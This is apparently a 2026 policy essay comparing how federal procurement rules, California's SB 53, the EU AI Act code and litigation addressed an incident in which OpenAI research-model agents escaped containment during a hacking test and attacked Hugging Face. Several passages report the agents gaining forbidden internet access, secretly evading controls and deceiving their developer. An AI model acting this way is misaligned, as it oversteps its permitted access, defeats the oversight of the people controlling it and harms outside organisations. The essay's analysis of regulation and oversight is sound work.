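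Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, told an audience of vendors that the incident had "unequivocally changed" cybersecurity. Nextgov/FCW's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026) quotes his warning to companies that say they can't fix a dangerous known flaw within days: "I don’t want you in the federal marketplace". He announced no enforcement action and didn't say FedRAMP would remove any provider.

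Waterman was speaking to potential victims of AI attacks. Under FedRAMP's new rules, vendors must start reducing the risk from their most serious exposed flaws within two or four days. A June directive from the government's cybersecurity agency had already led FedRAMP to bring these rules forward, so the break-in can't have prompted them. Faster patching helps against AI agents that exploit known flaws, but the agents at Hugging Face also used previously unknown ones.

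The table shows what is publicly known about how officials took the break-in into account.

| Decision or action | Date in 2026 | Link to the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's tests of GPT-5.6 before full release | By 7 July | None, because the attack on Hugging Face came later |
| GPT-5.6 opens to federal customers | 10 July | None, for the same reason |
| White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios receives a briefing and monitors the case | By 23 July | Direct |
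| House members propose emergency shutdown powers and independent security audits | By 23 July | Direct |
| Waterman warns vendors about slow patching | 23 July | Direct, but with no enforcement |
| The health department's staff get GPT-5.6, including Sol | Late July | No public evidence |
| The administration finishes its framework for early access | Around the start of August | No public evidence |
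| The Pentagon adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil | 31 August | No public evidence |
| GSA agrees to a new discount with OpenAI | 10 September | No public evidence |

Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes the two House proposals. One would let the homeland security department order a company to shut down a model after a dangerous loss of control. The other would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo audits by firms accredited by the Commerce Department. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner had proposed mandatory tests by the National Security Agency.

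Despite the lack of public evidence, officials at the health department, GSA or the Pentagon may have asked OpenAI about the break-in privately and been satisfied with the answers. The framework for early access is classified. The Pentagon launched ChatGPT with a model older than GPT-5.6, but nobody has said that the break-in was the reason. By 4 August, when Kelley reported on the new models' availability, the public record showed only that agencies could use them and that FedRAMP's certification still applied.

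Keeping GPT-5.6 may still have been the right decision. The agencies' version had the filters and refusals that OpenAI had switched off or weakened for the test, and the agencies couldn't use the research model that did most of the damage. Banning the chatbot would not have made OpenAI's laboratory safer, except by making the company lose money and prestige.

However, the incident showed how OpenAI responded to warning signs as well as how its models behaved. According to the company's August account, one of its teams had noticed agents gaining forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't understand its significance. OpenAI was showing GPT-5.6 to the government during part of that period, and it isn't clear whether the company disclosed the problem. An agency that plans to give a vendor's agents access to its systems has good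 reason to ask how well that vendor notices agents breaking their limits.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must do the following:

- publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, what safeguards they apply and how they protect unreleased weights, and then follow it;
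- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside testers;
- regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

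These duties bear directly on decisions like the release of GPT-5.6. In June OpenAI judged that Sol fell below its framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking, because in tests on two web browsers Sol found flaws but never built a complete working attack by itself. A "Critical" rating would have required safeguards during development, the stage at which the research model escaped. SB 53 lets the state punish a company that ignores its own thresholds, but the company decides where to set them.

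The law might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if the deception shows materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this covers agents that secretly evaded controls during a hacking test. The state keeps these reports confidential, so the public wouldn't necessarily know whether OpenAI had filed one.

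The duties that apply to each frontier model would not cover a powerful model trained with less computing power. SB 53 may not last in its present form. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how they can do this, and companies that don't sign it must show another way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

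The chapter names four dangers that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Before a signatory releases a model in Europe, it must decide whether the risks are acceptable under criteria it has set in advance, and hold the model back if they aren't. It must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision, and should normally use independent outside evaluators. Signatories protect the model's weights against theft and report serious incidents, sometimes within days.

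This comes closer than SB 53 to an outside check on the release decision, since a regulator receives the developer's reasoning and can challenge it. The penalties are also much larger. From August 2026, the Act lets the European Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for a single violation.

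Signatories still choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Commission gained the power to fine them only a few months ago. The code may also do less about research models like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, because the Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market.

### Lawsuits

A lawsuit doesn't need a safety standard agreed in advance, because a court can decide afterwards whether a company was careless. Families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over the deaths of teenagers who used their products. Both companies later added protections for minors. Regulators and journalists were also pressing the companies, but the lawsuits probably contributed to these changes, which reached ordinary users.

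California has now brought a case much closer to catastrophic risk. On 16 November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. A win for the state would give developers a strong reason to contain models better during tests, including models they never intend to sell.

The threat of a lawsuit deters companies less when the possible harm is catastrophic, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but a company worth $300 billion has an expected loss of at most $300 million. After a large enough disaster, a court ruling would also come too late for most of the people it was meant to protect.

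### Which pressures set the bar

On catastrophic risk, all of these pressures appear to do more than the government's chatbot rules. The strongest immediate pressure in 2026 came from the Commerce Department and the White House, which changed Fable 5's safeguards and delayed GPT-5.6 for everyone. This pressure is also the least predictable, because the controls on Anthropic followed a single disputed report, the rules are now classified, and the administration could stop asking for delays at any time.

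SB 53 and the EU code are more likely to shape a developer's routine, because they apply to each major release and require the developer to write down how it judged the dangers. They are weakest on how much risk is too much, which they largely leave to the developer. The break-in also led OpenAI to delay some of its training runs, tighten controls on its research systems and, as Coleman reported, plan a slower release for its next model.

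The chatbot rules had no comparable effect on GPT-5.6. OpenAI's FedRAMP certification let agencies get the models a day after the public, and it stayed in place after one of the models took part in an attack on another company. The rules could have more effect if GSA required models to pass a CAISI test for dangerous capabilities before their vendors could join USAi. A vendor whose model failed would probably struggle to explain why it was safe enough for everyone else.
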